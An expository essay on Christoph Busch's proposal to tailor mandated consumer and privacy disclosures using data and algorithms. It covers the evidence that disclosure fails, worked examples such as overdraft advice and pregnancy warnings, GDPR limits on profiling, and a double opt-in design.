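# Christoph Busch's "Implementing Personalized Law": tailoring consumer and privacy disclosures to the individual

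## Standard disclosures and the first proposals to tailor them, up to 2018

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück in Germany, published the essay *Implementing Personalized Law* in the *University of Chicago Law Review* in 2019. It is about the information that consumer and privacy law require businesses to disclose. Busch argues that data and algorithms could replace the standard notice, which is identical for every reader, with information selected for the individual. Each person would then have less to read and more reason to read it. Much of the essay concerns how to make such a system lawful and enforceable.

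### Mandated disclosure and the average consumer

A mandated disclosure is information that the law requires a business to give a consumer, usually before a contract or before the business collects personal data. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 contains a long list of them. For example, Article 6(1)(s) requires an online seller to tell the buyer about any relevant interoperability of digital content with hardware and software that the seller knows of or could reasonably be expected to know of. Under European Commission guidance, this means stating the operating system, version number, processor speed and graphics card. Busch gives the example of a typical notice saying that the software requires Mac OS X version 10.5 or later. A buyer who doesn't know which operating system her computer runs can't tell from this notice whether the software will work, even though the notice gives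 her everything the directive requires.

Such duties rest on the information paradigm, the assumption that people who have enough information can protect their own interests. EU law uses the average consumer as the standard for how much is enough. The European Court of Justice described this consumer in 1998 as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Busch calls such a legal category a typification, meaning that it treats different cases as if they were alike. Typifications are easy to draft, follow and apply in court, but they produce errors, because a rule for the average buyer burdens some people who have no use for it and gives others less than they need. In Busch's account, the law tolerates these errors because the people who run it can handle only so much detail. If computers can handle more, the sensible level of detail changes too.

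Privacy law's version of the paradigm is notice and consent, in which a company tells people how it will use their data and they agree or refuse. Americans more often call it "notice and choice", and the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the underlying model "privacy self-management". European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, consent is only one of several lawful grounds for processing personal data. But Articles 12 to 14 still contain long lists of what a company must tell the people concerned.

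Disclosure duties have had support from both sides of politics. Believers in free markets see them as light regulation that corrects the imbalance of information between buyer and seller while leaving prices, quality and contract terms alone. People who care more about consumer autonomy value them as a means of self-determination.

### The case that disclosure fails

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar of Chicago and Carl Schneider of Michigan, made the most sustained attack on this consensus. They circulated *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* as a working paper in 2010, published it in 2011 and followed it with a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, in 2014. They found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, surveyed the empirical literature on whether such mandates work, and concluded that they mostly do not. One of their examples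 is an Illinois lending statute that explains, in one 71-word sentence, how to compute unearned finance charges under "the Rule of 78ths".

Many people had complained about bad notices, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider went further and called failure "inherent in the technique". They argue that mandates rest on false assumptions about how people live, think and decide, and about the decisions themselves. For a mandate to work, the lawmaker has to pick the right facts and put them into a workable rule; the business has to interpret the rule, assemble the data and comply in good faith; and the consumer has to obtain the information, understand it and reason from it. They consider each of these steps unlikely to succeed, and the mandate fails if any one of them does. They also argue that mandates drive out better regulation. Their criticism, however, covers only "a standard disclosure", meaning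 pre-packaged information that the lawmaker thinks the recipient needs.

The clearest evidence concerns whether consumers read disclosures at all. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, cites a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) of the browsing of over 90,000 American households. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers for retail software opened a licence agreement. By contrast, 59 per cent of respondents in a 2015 German survey claimed to read privacy notices always or mostly, according to Thorun's *Datenschutz das neue Bio* (2019). The figures come from different countries and concern different documents, but those differences can hardly explain so large a gap.

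An obvious remedy is a shorter and clearer notice. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested this experimentally with a fake online survey about risky sexual behaviour, presented as part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw one of six versions of a notice describing the same privacy policy. The versions ranged from following all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, to following none. A control group saw a blank screen.

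The design of the notice did not change what respondents understood about their rights or what they were willing to reveal. In *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, a University of Chicago Law School account, Chilton adds that the best-practice version openly told people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurers. Respondents were very pleased with the policy, and the control group was also satisfied. Ben-Shahar and Chilton had circulated their draft before collecting any data because they expected readers to distrust a result that agreed with Ben-Shahar's published views.

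Busch reports a similar result from Germany, where a one-page privacy notice did not significantly improve comprehension. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection had presented the notice as a template in November 2015, and Sara Elisa Kettner, Christian Thorun and Max Vetter examined it in a 2018 study.

Inattention is only part of the problem. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) showed Americans vague or explicit excerpts from real privacy policies. The experiment on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's scanning of email used a census-weighted sample of 1,441 people, many of whom read closely. The explicit wording still made no measurable difference. Whichever text they had seen, people believed they had authorized practices they found highly intrusive.

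*Bolder is Better* (Ebert et al., 2021) cites two experiments that favoured shorter notices, one of which found higher recall, but participants in both had been told to read. In another experiment, without that instruction, only 26 per cent read the policy. The British government considered the question open enough to commission new tests from the Behavioural Insights Team, which tried 18 techniques in six online experiments between May and July 2018 and used the results in a guide for businesses. Simplification may well help people who have been told to read a notice, but it is harder to help those who come across one while doing something else. Ben-Shahar (2017) told Congress in November 2017 that simplification had failed for decades and that legislators worried about data collection should look for remedies other than disclosure.

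### Porat and Strahilevitz's answer

Strahilevitz and Kugler assigned texts to readers at random. The law could instead match the notice to its reader, as Ariel Porat of Tel Aviv University and Lior Strahilevitz of the University of Chicago had already proposed in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014). The paper starts with default rules, which apply unless a person chooses otherwise. When someone dies without a will, for example, a default divides the estate. Research cited in the paper found that 55 per cent of married fathers left everything to their spouse, against 34 per cent of married mothers. Defaults are usually meant to spare people the trouble of arranging what most of them would want anyway, so if men and women want different things, a separate default for each may work better.

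They call a default "crude" if it depends on one visible trait, such as sex or age. They prefer "granular" defaults, which draw on many traits and on past behaviour, because crude ones are imprecise and can be morally objectionable. In their view, tailoring should continue until the next refinement costs more than it saves.

Porat and Strahilevitz rely partly on personality to predict what a given person would want. Psychologists commonly describe personality by the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. These traits help to predict behaviour, and they can be inferred from records of behaviour without a questionnaire. Researchers at Microsoft and Cambridge built a model that used Facebook activity to predict 33 per cent of the variation in extraversion, 26 per cent in neuroticism and 17 per cent in conscientiousness. That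 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the traits may also fail to predict legal preferences. In a pilot survey of about 340 people, which Strahilevitz ran with Matthew Kugler, none of the five traits had a statistically significant relationship with being an organ donor. Social conservatism did, but it explained only 9 per cent of the variation, which Porat and Strahilevitz concede is probably too little to justify different defaults.

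Their more original idea is to pay a small group to read contract terms carefully, which hardly anyone does now, and to base everyone else's defaults on the group's choices. The law would enlist one million Americans as "guinea pigs" and give them modest pay, full information and ample time to choose among terms. A public agency or an industry consortium would record their choices, characteristics and behaviour. Software would then match each of the other 314 million Americans with the most similar guinea pigs, whose chosen terms would become that person's defaults. People could inspect their own profiles, ask for corrections and contract for different terms.

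For disclosures, the guinea pigs would instead read warnings and rate how useful each one was, once immediately and again several weeks later. Everyone else would see the warnings that similar people had found useful, and could ask for the rest. This is a personalized disclosure, one whose content, prominence or timing fits the individual recipient. A single man living alone would no longer have to read about a medicine's effects in pregnancy, and the parent of a child with a peanut allergy might get an "Are you sure?" message at the checkout. Porat and Strahilevitz also mention a problem with buying for others. A parent with no allergies at home who buys snacks for a kindergarten class would have to remember to ask for allergy information, because the profile covers only the parent's own household.

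They found fewer objections to tailored disclosures than to tailored defaults. With tailored defaults, two buyers may pay the same price for different contractual rights, so that one subsidizes the other, and shoppers may change their habits to earn a better profile. These worries have little force when only the warnings differ. Concerns about privacy and stereotyping remained, as did the risk that a patient who is not shown a warning about a very rare side effect will suffer it. They argued that courts should refuse damages in such a case and leave compensation to social insurance, but that firms should be liable for negligent or reckless profiling.

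Porat and Strahilevitz also made this argument in reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, whose criticisms, they wrote, were "not critiques of disclosure as such but rather of impersonal disclosure". The reply is half right. It fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's definition of their target as pre-packaged information, and it answers the complaint about length, since irrelevant warnings bury relevant ones. But a tailored warning still needs a reader who notices it and can reason from it. An excess of irrelevant text does not explain why respondents were as content with a blank screen as with a notice. Porat and Strahilevitz had not tested tailored warnings themselves, and urged regulators to fund pilot projects.

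Philipp Hacker brought the idea to European law in *Personalizing EU Private Law* (2017), which extends it from disclosures to nudges and mandates. Busch cites Hacker's example of a shopper whose purchase history shows that she tends to miss the deadline for withdrawing from a sale. The law could require the seller to highlight that deadline whenever she orders.

### The Chicago symposium of April 2018

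By 2018, scholars were using the term "personalized law" for legal rules whose content varies with the characteristics of the person they apply to. Some European scholars called it "granular law". On 27 and 28 April that year, the University of Chicago Law Review's *Symposium on Personalized Law* brought together proponents of the idea and some sceptics. The organizers included Ben-Shahar, the best-known critic of disclosure, and Porat and Strahilevitz, who had answered him. Busch presented his paper on the contract-law panel, alongside Ben-Shahar and Porat, and the journal published the symposium papers in 2019.

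Ben-Shahar and Porat, in *Personalizing Mandatory Rules in Contract Law*, took up the strongest form of consumer protection, rights that no contract can remove. (They made the wider case for personalized law in a book in 2021.) A 72-hour right to cancel a loan may be useless to the most vulnerable borrowers, who need longer to see what they have signed, while two weeks to return an online purchase is too long for people who buy with the intention of sending things back. They work through an example with two types of consumer, in dollars:

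| Protection | Value to A | Cost of serving A | Net for A | Value to B | Cost of serving B | Net for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 8 | 10 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| High | 12 | 20 | −8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

If A and B must have the same level of protection, low protection is best. It yields a joint surplus of $2, while no protection yields nothing and high protection loses $2. A law that could treat them differently would give A no protection and B high protection, for a surplus of $6. It would also end a cross-subsidy, since at a uniform price of $6 for low protection, B pays three times what she costs the seller and A pays much less than he costs. But A, who would lose the right, values it more than B does at either level. Ben-Shahar and Porat acknowledge that people with the greater need may sometimes be too expensive to protect.

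Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett gave the introductory lecture. In *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, they ask of every project of this kind how lawmakers set the objective of a personalized law and how citizens learn what it requires of them. Ordinary legislation can leave its purpose vague, but an algorithm needs a precisely specified objective. An algorithm instructed only to minimize car accidents would set the speed limit at zero.

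In *Privatizing Personalized Law*, Andrew Verstein argued that private bodies are often better placed than the state to personalize rules, and gave commodity exchanges as an example. At the Chicago Board of Trade, a trader whose position in treasury bond futures reaches $1 billion must stop buying until the exchange has reviewed the trader's strategy and given an individual instruction. A uniform ceiling applies only at $3 billion.

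Busch proposed a milder form of personalization than Ben-Shahar and Porat. If the algorithm misjudges a consumer under their scheme, she may lose a legal right, whereas under his she may miss a warning she needed, which can do serious harm but leaves her contract unchanged. Casey and Niblett's problem of communication is also smaller, because a disclosure duty binds the business and gives the consumer no rule to obey. Their problem of the objective remains, since somebody must still define what makes information relevant to a particular person. Busch's essay focuses on the questions that Ben-Shahar and Porat had expressly left aside as too important for a short essay: which data to use, how to build the algorithm and how to protect people's privacy.

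## What the 2019 essay would tailor, and with what data

The theoretical case for tailoring rests on the errors of typifications, which cover some people needlessly and leave out others. If lawmakers accept these errors only because people can process so little information, computers that process far more could, in Busch's words, "redefine the optimal complexity of legal rules". He compares today's standard notices to Henry Ford's offer of a car in any colour as long as it was black. Manufacturers have since learned to customize goods for millions of buyers, and he thinks lawmakers could do the same with information.

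Let g be the number of distinctions a rule draws between people, E(g) the cost of its errors and C(g) the cost of its complexity. The best rule minimizes E(g) + C(g), so lawmakers should keep adding distinctions until the next one would add more complexity cost than it saves in errors. If computers lower the complexity cost of every further distinction and nothing else changes, the best g rises or stays the same, and to that extent Busch's conclusion follows.

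But computing is only part of C(g). Finer rules also need more personal data, someone to check the results and a procedure for people the system has misclassified, and faster processors don't make all of that easy. Legislatures have other reasons to generalize. People can learn a uniform rule in advance and argue about it in public, and it treats them as equals. E(g) also falls only if the data capture the differences that matter. "Low-income extravert", a category Busch uses later in the essay, is itself a typification, and a system can put someone in the wrong one.

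Disclosure is nevertheless a good place to try the argument, because the business's software handles the complexity and the consumer gets a shorter text.

### Software, travel insurance and pregnancy

Busch's mildest example concerns the duty to tell buyers which hardware and software a digital product works with. An online shop can detect the customer's device, so instead of naming an operating system it could write, "This product is compatible with the computer that you are currently using." Details about other systems would move to a second layer that opens on request. The shop needs only what it can detect from her device at that moment, not a record of her past. She would no longer have to find out her version number and compare it with a list. The message would mislead her only if she were buying for another machine, such as the one in her office.

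Tailoring travel insurance disclosures requires more data. The EU's 2002 directive on the distance marketing of financial services required sellers to describe the main characteristics of the service. The EU repealed the directive in June 2026 after moving its rules into the Consumer Rights Directive. Busch imagines a credit card company that offers a policy to one of its cardholders. If her card records show regular trips to Iraq or Libya and the policy excludes those countries, the company would have to display the exclusion prominently. This would help people who travel there regularly, but someone planning a first trip to Libya would have no such record and would have to find the exclusion in the ordinary text, although she may need the warning just as much.

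Busch's pregnancy example draws on the American retailer Target, which had found that pregnant women tended to buy certain nutritional supplements in the first trimester, unscented lotion in the second and hand sanitizer close to the due date. Target used these patterns to send them advertising and coupons. Busch imagines a law that would oblige a retailer with such knowledge to use it to protect customers too, by showing a warning when a woman with a high "pregnancy prediction score" puts alcohol or raw cheese in her online basket. He concedes that this may seem "a little bit creepy and overly paternalistic". He says the law could now require such warnings, but leaves policymakers to decide whether it should.

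Suppose a shop under such a duty has 1,000 customers, 50 of them pregnant, and its software recognizes 90 per cent of those 50 but also flags 10 per cent of everyone else. The shop would warn 45 pregnant women, miss five, and warn 95 people who are not pregnant. A label on every bottle would reach all 50 pregnant women but would be irrelevant to the other 950 customers. The shop could avoid missing the five by keeping the label and adding the personal message. That would make the warning more noticeable for those who need it, but it would not give anyone less to read.

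### Overdraft advice for extraverts

Busch's most detailed example builds on an existing German rule. Since 2016, banks have had to offer advice to customers who rely heavily on their overdrafts, which are convenient but comparatively expensive. Busch cites section 504(1) of the Civil Code for this duty, but it is in section 504a, as the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation shows; section 504 covers overdraft facilities in general. The bank must make the offer when a customer has used the overdraft continuously for six months and has drawn, on average, more than 75 per cent of the agreed limit. If she accepts, the bank must discuss cheaper alternatives and the consequences of continuing to use the overdraft, and tell her about advice agencies where appropriate. If she declines, the bank must repeat the offer when the conditions are met again, unless she has expressly refused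 further offers.

Busch calls this a crude personalized warning, because it goes only to customers whose own accounts suggest that they are vulnerable. He would refine it by personality. For extraverts on low incomes, the threshold might be 60 per cent instead of 75, or three months instead of six. On a limit of €2,000, the present threshold is €1,500 and the lower one €1,200:

| Average overdraft, used continuously | Present rule | Low-income extravert, 60 per cent | Low-income extravert, three months |
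|---|---|---|---|
| €1,300 | No offer | Offer after six months | No offer |
| €1,600 | Offer after six months | Offer after six months | Offer after three months |

The case for treating extraverts differently rests on a study by Blaine Landis and Joe Gladstone of University College London, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Low-Income Extraverts Spend More on Status Than Introverted Peers*. They recruited 718 customers of a retail bank, gave them a short personality test and linked the results to 12 months of account data. Other people rated the status of each spending category, rating foreign air travel and electronics near the top and pawnbrokers and discount stores near the bottom. Among low-income participants, extraverts spent more on high-status categories than introverts did, even after the researchers adjusted for age, employment, savings and debt. The difference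 shrank as income rose.

Bank records are better evidence of spending than questionnaire answers, but the customers who agreed to take part may not be typical. Busch's argument also requires that status spending keeps low-income extraverts in financial difficulty. The study did not test this, because it measured what people bought and not whether they stayed overdrawn.

Research on related questions gives mixed support. *Workplace inequality is associated with status-signaling expenditure*, an analysis of transactions by 683,677 people, found that people with higher salaries spent the most on luxuries, particularly if they ranked low within an unequal workplace. Compulsive buying is closer to the harm Busch is concerned about. The review *What Do We Know When We Know a Compulsive Buying Person* reports that several studies link it to extraversion, while several others find no significant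 link. *Big Five Personality Traits and Compulsive Buying* reports an indirect relationship in the opposite direction, in which less extraverted people have lower self-esteem and therefore a higher risk of compulsive buying.

The bank would also have to find out who is an extravert. Busch suggests using the account itself or sources such as Facebook and Instagram, but the Facebook model that Porat and Strahilevitz relied on left two-thirds of the variation in extraversion unexplained. A German government bill on consumer credit, which came before the Bundestag in 2025, ruled out social networks as a source for creditworthiness checks, though that clause did not cover offers of advice.

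Personality seems a poor way to refine the threshold here, because the overdraft already gives the bank a more direct sign of trouble. At an illustrative interest rate of 10 per cent, a customer who is €1,300 overdrawn for six months pays €65, whether or not she is an extravert. If that is enough to justify offering advice, the law could lower the threshold for everyone. Including too many people would do little harm, since anyone can decline.

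Better targeting would not improve the advice either. In a paper on the original proposal, the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv, 2015) objected to pressing customers into talks with banks that have their own financial interest. It warned that replacing an overdraft with a loan sometimes increases the debt, and that loan terms are often hardly better because banks sell expensive and frequently useless insurance with the loan.

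Germany has since revised its consumer credit law, with effect from 20 November 2026 according to iff (2026), a Hamburg institute for financial services. The new act, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), keeps the thresholds of six months and 75 per cent. In section 504a it changes only the reference to advice agencies, so that banks must now point customers to debt advice services. Elsewhere it requires lenders to tell every borrower clearly, whatever her personality, when they have personalized her credit offer by automated processing of personal data.

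### Tailored privacy notices

Experiments had already shown that simpler privacy notices achieve little, and Busch takes this as a reason to try personalized ones. People differ in which data practices they object to. One user may object to a company recording her location, while another cares more about her browsing history, or accepts the use of her data for research but not for marketing. A tailored notice would list first the practices that matter to its reader.

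Busch finds some official encouragement for this in guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities, issued in April 2018. They recommend layered notices instead of a single long one. They also suggest "push" notices, which appear when a user is deciding whether to share something, and "pull" notices, which she can open for more information. The guidelines even allow companies to tailor information to the individual's position.

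A company first has to know what the reader cares about. Busch would infer this from her past behaviour, the preferences of similar users or her answers to a few questions. For the last method, he cites *Privacy Expectations and Preferences in an IoT World* (Emami-Naeini, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2017) and reports that three answers from each person were enough to predict their other answers with 88 per cent accuracy.

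The "IoT" of the title is the Internet of Things, everyday objects that collect data and connect to a network. Emami-Naeini and colleagues showed 14 short scenarios, drawn from a pool of 380, to each of 1,007 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one scenario, a smart watch tracks the wearer's position at work so that its manufacturer can determine emergency escape routes, and the manufacturer keeps the data until the wearer leaves for the day. The scenarios varied in the place, type of data, purpose, storage period and other features. Participants said how comfortable they felt with the data collection and whether they would allow it.

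To test prediction, the researchers picked 50 participants at random. They trained a model on the answers of the other participants and on three answers from the person in question, and then had it predict the rest of her answers. The figure of 88 per cent appears only in the paper's discussion, while the abstract gives "up to 86%". The detailed results are lower, and they include a comparison with a rule that always guesses the most common answer:

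| What the model predicted | Model's accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny | 79% | 53% |
| Comfortable or not, counting any guess as correct for neutral answers | 81% | 72% |
| Comfortable or not, leaving out neutral answers | 78% | 68% |

The model clearly learned something about whether people would allow collection, but in predicting their comfort it beat the simple guess by only about nine percentage points. When it predicted that someone would allow the collection, it was right 77 per cent of the time, so in nearly a quarter of those cases the person would have refused.

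"Three questions" also understates the model's inputs, which included whether the participant thought the data use in a given scenario would benefit her and whether she believed such collection already happens. She had answered those questions about the same scenarios for which the model was predicting outcomes. A company tailoring a notice for a new user would not have those answers. The scenarios were hypothetical, and Emami-Naeini and colleagues acknowledge that what people say about privacy often differs from what they do. They did not test whether a notice based on the predictions helps anyone to understand or decide.

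A company could also ask users what they prefer. *A Data-Driven Approach to Developing IoT Privacy-Setting Interfaces* used existing data on people's sharing preferences to construct a few ready-made profiles, from which the user picks one. The profiles captured preferences with 82 per cent accuracy, a 14 per cent improvement on a naive default setting. This figure can't be compared directly with those of Emami-Naeini and colleagues, but it suggests that a single deliberate choice may capture much of what a hidden prediction would.

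### Privacy assistants

Busch doubts that even good notices will be enough. Buildings, cars and cities will collect data about the people in them, and nobody can answer a separate request from every sensor. He therefore proposes privacy assistants, programs on a phone or wearable device that learn their user's preferences and answer most requests automatically.

A smart building, for example, would broadcast its privacy policy in a format that software can read. The policy might say that the building records who is in which room and keeps the data for a week. The visitor's software assistant would compare this policy with her preferences and, if they conflict, send the building her opt-out without interrupting her. From time to time it would ask for her explicit consent, so that its settings still match what she wants. Busch does not say how often. When Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked how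 often people would like a summary of the data collected about them, 63 per cent chose monthly and 23 per cent daily, which suggests that many would accept regular consent requests.

An assistant that applies a personalized default rule takes the proposal well beyond disclosure. It makes most of the decisions itself, while a tailored notice leaves them to the reader. If the assistant gets her preferences wrong, a company may collect data she would have refused to give, and she may never find out.

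The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had tried something similar in 2002 with the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. It allowed a browser to compare a site's privacy policy with the user's settings, so that the user could avoid sites that did not match. Busch thinks that P3P probably came too early, and that it failed largely because too few companies took part. Unreliable policies were another problem. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected the short machine-readable policies of some 33,000 websites and found errors in about a third of them. An assistant that relies on a false policy will make the wrong decision even if it has a perfectly accurate record of its user's preferences. Smart buildings would therefore need both a common format and someone to check that their policies are true.

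Busch supports the case for assistants by citing a 2008 psychology paper by Kathleen Vohs and colleagues on "decision fatigue", the idea that making many choices wears down self-control and leads to worse choices later. The broader theory behind it, which treats self-control as a resource that runs out with use, has done badly in large replications. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Vohs herself led a later test, published in 2021, which found an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants. Neither project tired people out by having them make choices, so the specific claim about decisions could still be right, but it has lost much of its theoretical support.

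The argument for assistants doesn't depend on it. Fifty requests a day at ten seconds each would take about 50 hours a year, and few people would spend that much time on privacy settings even if they didn't feel tired.

### Does tailored information change decisions?

Busch's essay does not test a personalized disclosure. Its examples are thought experiments, and the studies it cites are about people's preferences and habits, not their response to a tailored notice. Field experiments on related kinds of information give a rough idea of what to expect.

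The most encouraging evidence comes from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, whose members choose among many private plans for prescription drugs. Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison Friction*, sent one group a letter with personalized information about what the plans would cost them, and a comparison group a letter that only referred them to a website. In the first group 28 per cent changed plans, compared with 17 per cent in the second, and the personalized letter reduced predicted costs by an average of about $100 a year per recipient. Anyone could look up the plans online, so the gain came from sparing people that search.

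The results for credit cards are less hopeful. *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) reports a large randomized trial among indebted cardholders in Mexico. Prominent information about interest rates had no effect on their debts or defaults. Warnings against overconfidence and comparisons with other borrowers had modest effects at best.

The difference is plausible because the Medicare letter helped people with a choice they had to make anyway and showed them a cheaper option they could take at once. A borrower who learns that her debt is expensive still has to find the money to repay it. Busch's software message resembles the Medicare letter because it gives the buyer a usable answer at the moment of purchase. His overdraft warning is closer to the Mexican messages, and its success would depend less on identifying the right customers than on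 whether the bank has something better to offer them.

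## Feedback, privacy law and enforcement in the essay's design

### Learning from the people who read the notices

A tailored disclosure can be no better than the data and the algorithm behind it. In Busch's example of how such a system can go wrong, a reader interested in sociology buys *Love as Passion*, a study of intimacy by the social theorist Niklas Luhmann, and Amazon keeps recommending erotic literature to her.

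To catch such errors, Busch wants personalized disclosures to be a "learning" system. Online shops already ask "Was this review helpful to you?", and he thinks asking the same question about disclosures would improve the targeting even if few people answered. Companies could also run randomized trials, as Google and Facebook do every day when they show different versions of a page to different users. The system would monitor what consumers understood and what they then decided. It would also follow changes in their lives. If a customer's purchases began to suggest that she was pregnant or could no longer tolerate gluten, the relevant health warnings would become more prominent.

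Busch also uses feedback to answer an objection of principle. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had accused supporters of disclosure of thinking that they "know better than the people intended to receive disclosures" what those people need. Busch likens this criticism to Friedrich Hayek's warning, in his 1974 Nobel lecture, against acting on knowledge of society that nobody has. Tailoring is open to the same charge, because whoever designs the algorithm has to make assumptions about what is relevant to whom. Busch replies that feedback would test those assumptions against actual consumers' experience.

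Ratings can do only part of this, because people can't rate what they haven't seen. Suppose a card company highlights the countries its travel insurance excludes, but only for customers who regularly go there. Among the 10,000 other customers, 20 are planning a first trip to one of those countries. Those 20 can't report that a prominent warning would have helped, while the regular travellers rate theirs highly, so the ratings make the system look better than it is.

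A randomized trial could reveal the gap, but it would show many people a warning they don't need. If the company showed the prominent warning to 500 of the 10,000, chosen at random, it would reach on average one of the 20, and her answer would be hard to notice among the other 499. A larger trial would reach more of the 20, but it would also show more people the irrelevant text that tailoring was supposed to remove. Porat and Strahilevitz's paid readers would have an advantage here because they would rate warnings chosen for the study.

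Helpfulness is a doubtful measure. In Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment, people were very pleased with a privacy policy that announced the sale of their data. A regulator would learn more from tests of comprehension and records of later decisions, but someone must first define a correct answer or a good decision, and Hayek distrusted that judgement. The regulator also could not leave the choice of measure to the retailer, because a retailer that tests its pages for sales will drop any warning that puts buyers off.

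### What the GDPR allows

Busch admits that profiling people to give them better privacy notices may look like "fighting fire with fire". The GDPR permits profiling under certain conditions, which he discusses in turn.

Busch says that the GDPR would require a national or European law allowing companies to collect data for personalizing disclosures. That is true if companies are obliged to personalize, but a company that tailors its notices voluntarily can rely on its customers' consent as the legal basis instead.

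A law that makes companies process personal data must also serve a public interest and be proportionate. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of private interests online. The Court accepted the aim of fighting corruption but ruled out publishing the names of spouses and partners, partly because the commission could check the declarations itself. A court could apply the same reasoning to a duty to infer pregnancy from shopping baskets. Defenders of that duty would have to show that it achieved something a label on every bottle could not, since a label requires no personal data.

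Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorizes the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Busch relies on the exception for legislation, which he calls "essentially an opening clause".

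Selecting a notice is not obviously a decision of this kind. The German legal scholars Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen, in *Personalized Information Duties* (2022), think it is, because an algorithm that gives a person only certain information produces a legal effect. Their view is plausible when the system leaves out a health warning, but it seems too broad for a message confirming that software will run on the customer's computer.

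The Court has since read Article 22 broadly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the details of its calculation, citing trade secrecy, and said its business partners made the actual decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because banks refused nearly every applicant whose score was too low. By the same logic, a firm that sold banks extraversion scores for Busch's overdraft warnings could itself come under Article 22 if the warnings significantly affected customers.

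The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, and narrowed the opening clause. A national law that authorizes automated decisions must require sound statistical methods, the correction of errors and protection against discrimination. It must let people challenge the decision and obtain human intervention, and it can't override the GDPR's general principles or its rules on legal grounds. If Article 22 covers tailored notices, a customer who disputes her category must be able to reach a person who can change it, which would be expensive to provide for a line of text at an online checkout.

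The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and other sensitive matters. Busch writes that Article 22(4) bars profiling based on such data "unless there is explicit consent", but the text that the Court quoted in 2023 also allows decisions based on such data where processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, under a proportionate law with specific safeguards. Busch concludes that personalized disclosures would often require explicit consent, but a legislature could try to require some, such as allergy warnings, without it. The legislature would have to show that the public interest was substantial and that the warnings could not work without the data.

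Case law better supports Busch's suggestion that Article 22(4) could cover sensitive facts inferred from ordinary data. In the Lithuanian case, the Court held that the stricter protection applies to a partner's name if a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. It went further in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), known as *Lindenapotheke* after a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. The Court held that an order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer is only probably the person who will take it. The seller must explain how it will use the data and ask for explicit consent.

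The judgment concerned medicines, which have known therapeutic uses, and does not settle whether a purchase of unscented lotion is health data. A pregnancy prediction score is easier to classify as health data, because its purpose is to estimate something about the customer's body and the Court has said that probability is enough.

### The double opt-in

Busch prefers to require consent on principle, whether or not Article 22(4) demands it, and cites the maxim *volenti non fit iniuria* (a willing person suffers no wrong). Consumers would choose between standard and personalized information, and those who refused profiling would get less relevant notices. He also considers giving businesses a choice. A business would have to personalize its disclosures only if it already collected the relevant data for other purposes, such as advertising. Busch calls this combination a double opt-in.

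| | Business profiles its customers | Business does not profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Consumer consents** | Personalized disclosure | Standard disclosure |
| **Consumer refuses** | Standard disclosure | Standard disclosure |

When a consenting consumer deals with a business that profiles its customers, the business's duty to tailor its disclosures grows with what it knows about her: "a more granular consumer profile means more granular disclosure". A card company that keeps only monthly totals would have to give her the standard insurance notice. If it recorded the country of each payment, it would have to highlight the exclusions that matter to a regular traveller. If it knew she had a flight next month, it might have to warn her about that trip.

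This gives the company a reason to hold less data about its customers, or to pretend that it does. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, expect people and firms subject to personalized laws to give regulators incomplete or inaccurate information and to manipulate the algorithms. The card company might delete the country data, which would be good for privacy, or hide it from the authority. It is less likely to give up profiling altogether. If targeted advertising earns it €5 a year per customer and tailored disclosures cost 50 cents, profiling is still profitable.

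If the consumer refuses and the business profiles, the outcome depends on what she has refused. Busch says she gets a "higher level of privacy protection", which suggests that all profiling of her stops. The business would then lose its advertising profile too, so it would press her to consent, perhaps by promoting its helpful warnings. But if her refusal covers only the disclosures, the business might continue profiling her for advertising on another legal ground while escaping the duty to tailor. It would then want her to refuse, and she would get personalized advertising but standardized warnings. Busch leaves this point open, and legislators would have to settle it.

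A consumer who wants tailored information gets none from a business that does not profile its customers. This spares small or privacy-friendly shops from having to build a surveillance system, but the most intrusive retailers may then offer the best warnings. Where neither side wants profiling, the consumer gets the standard notice, which she probably won't read.

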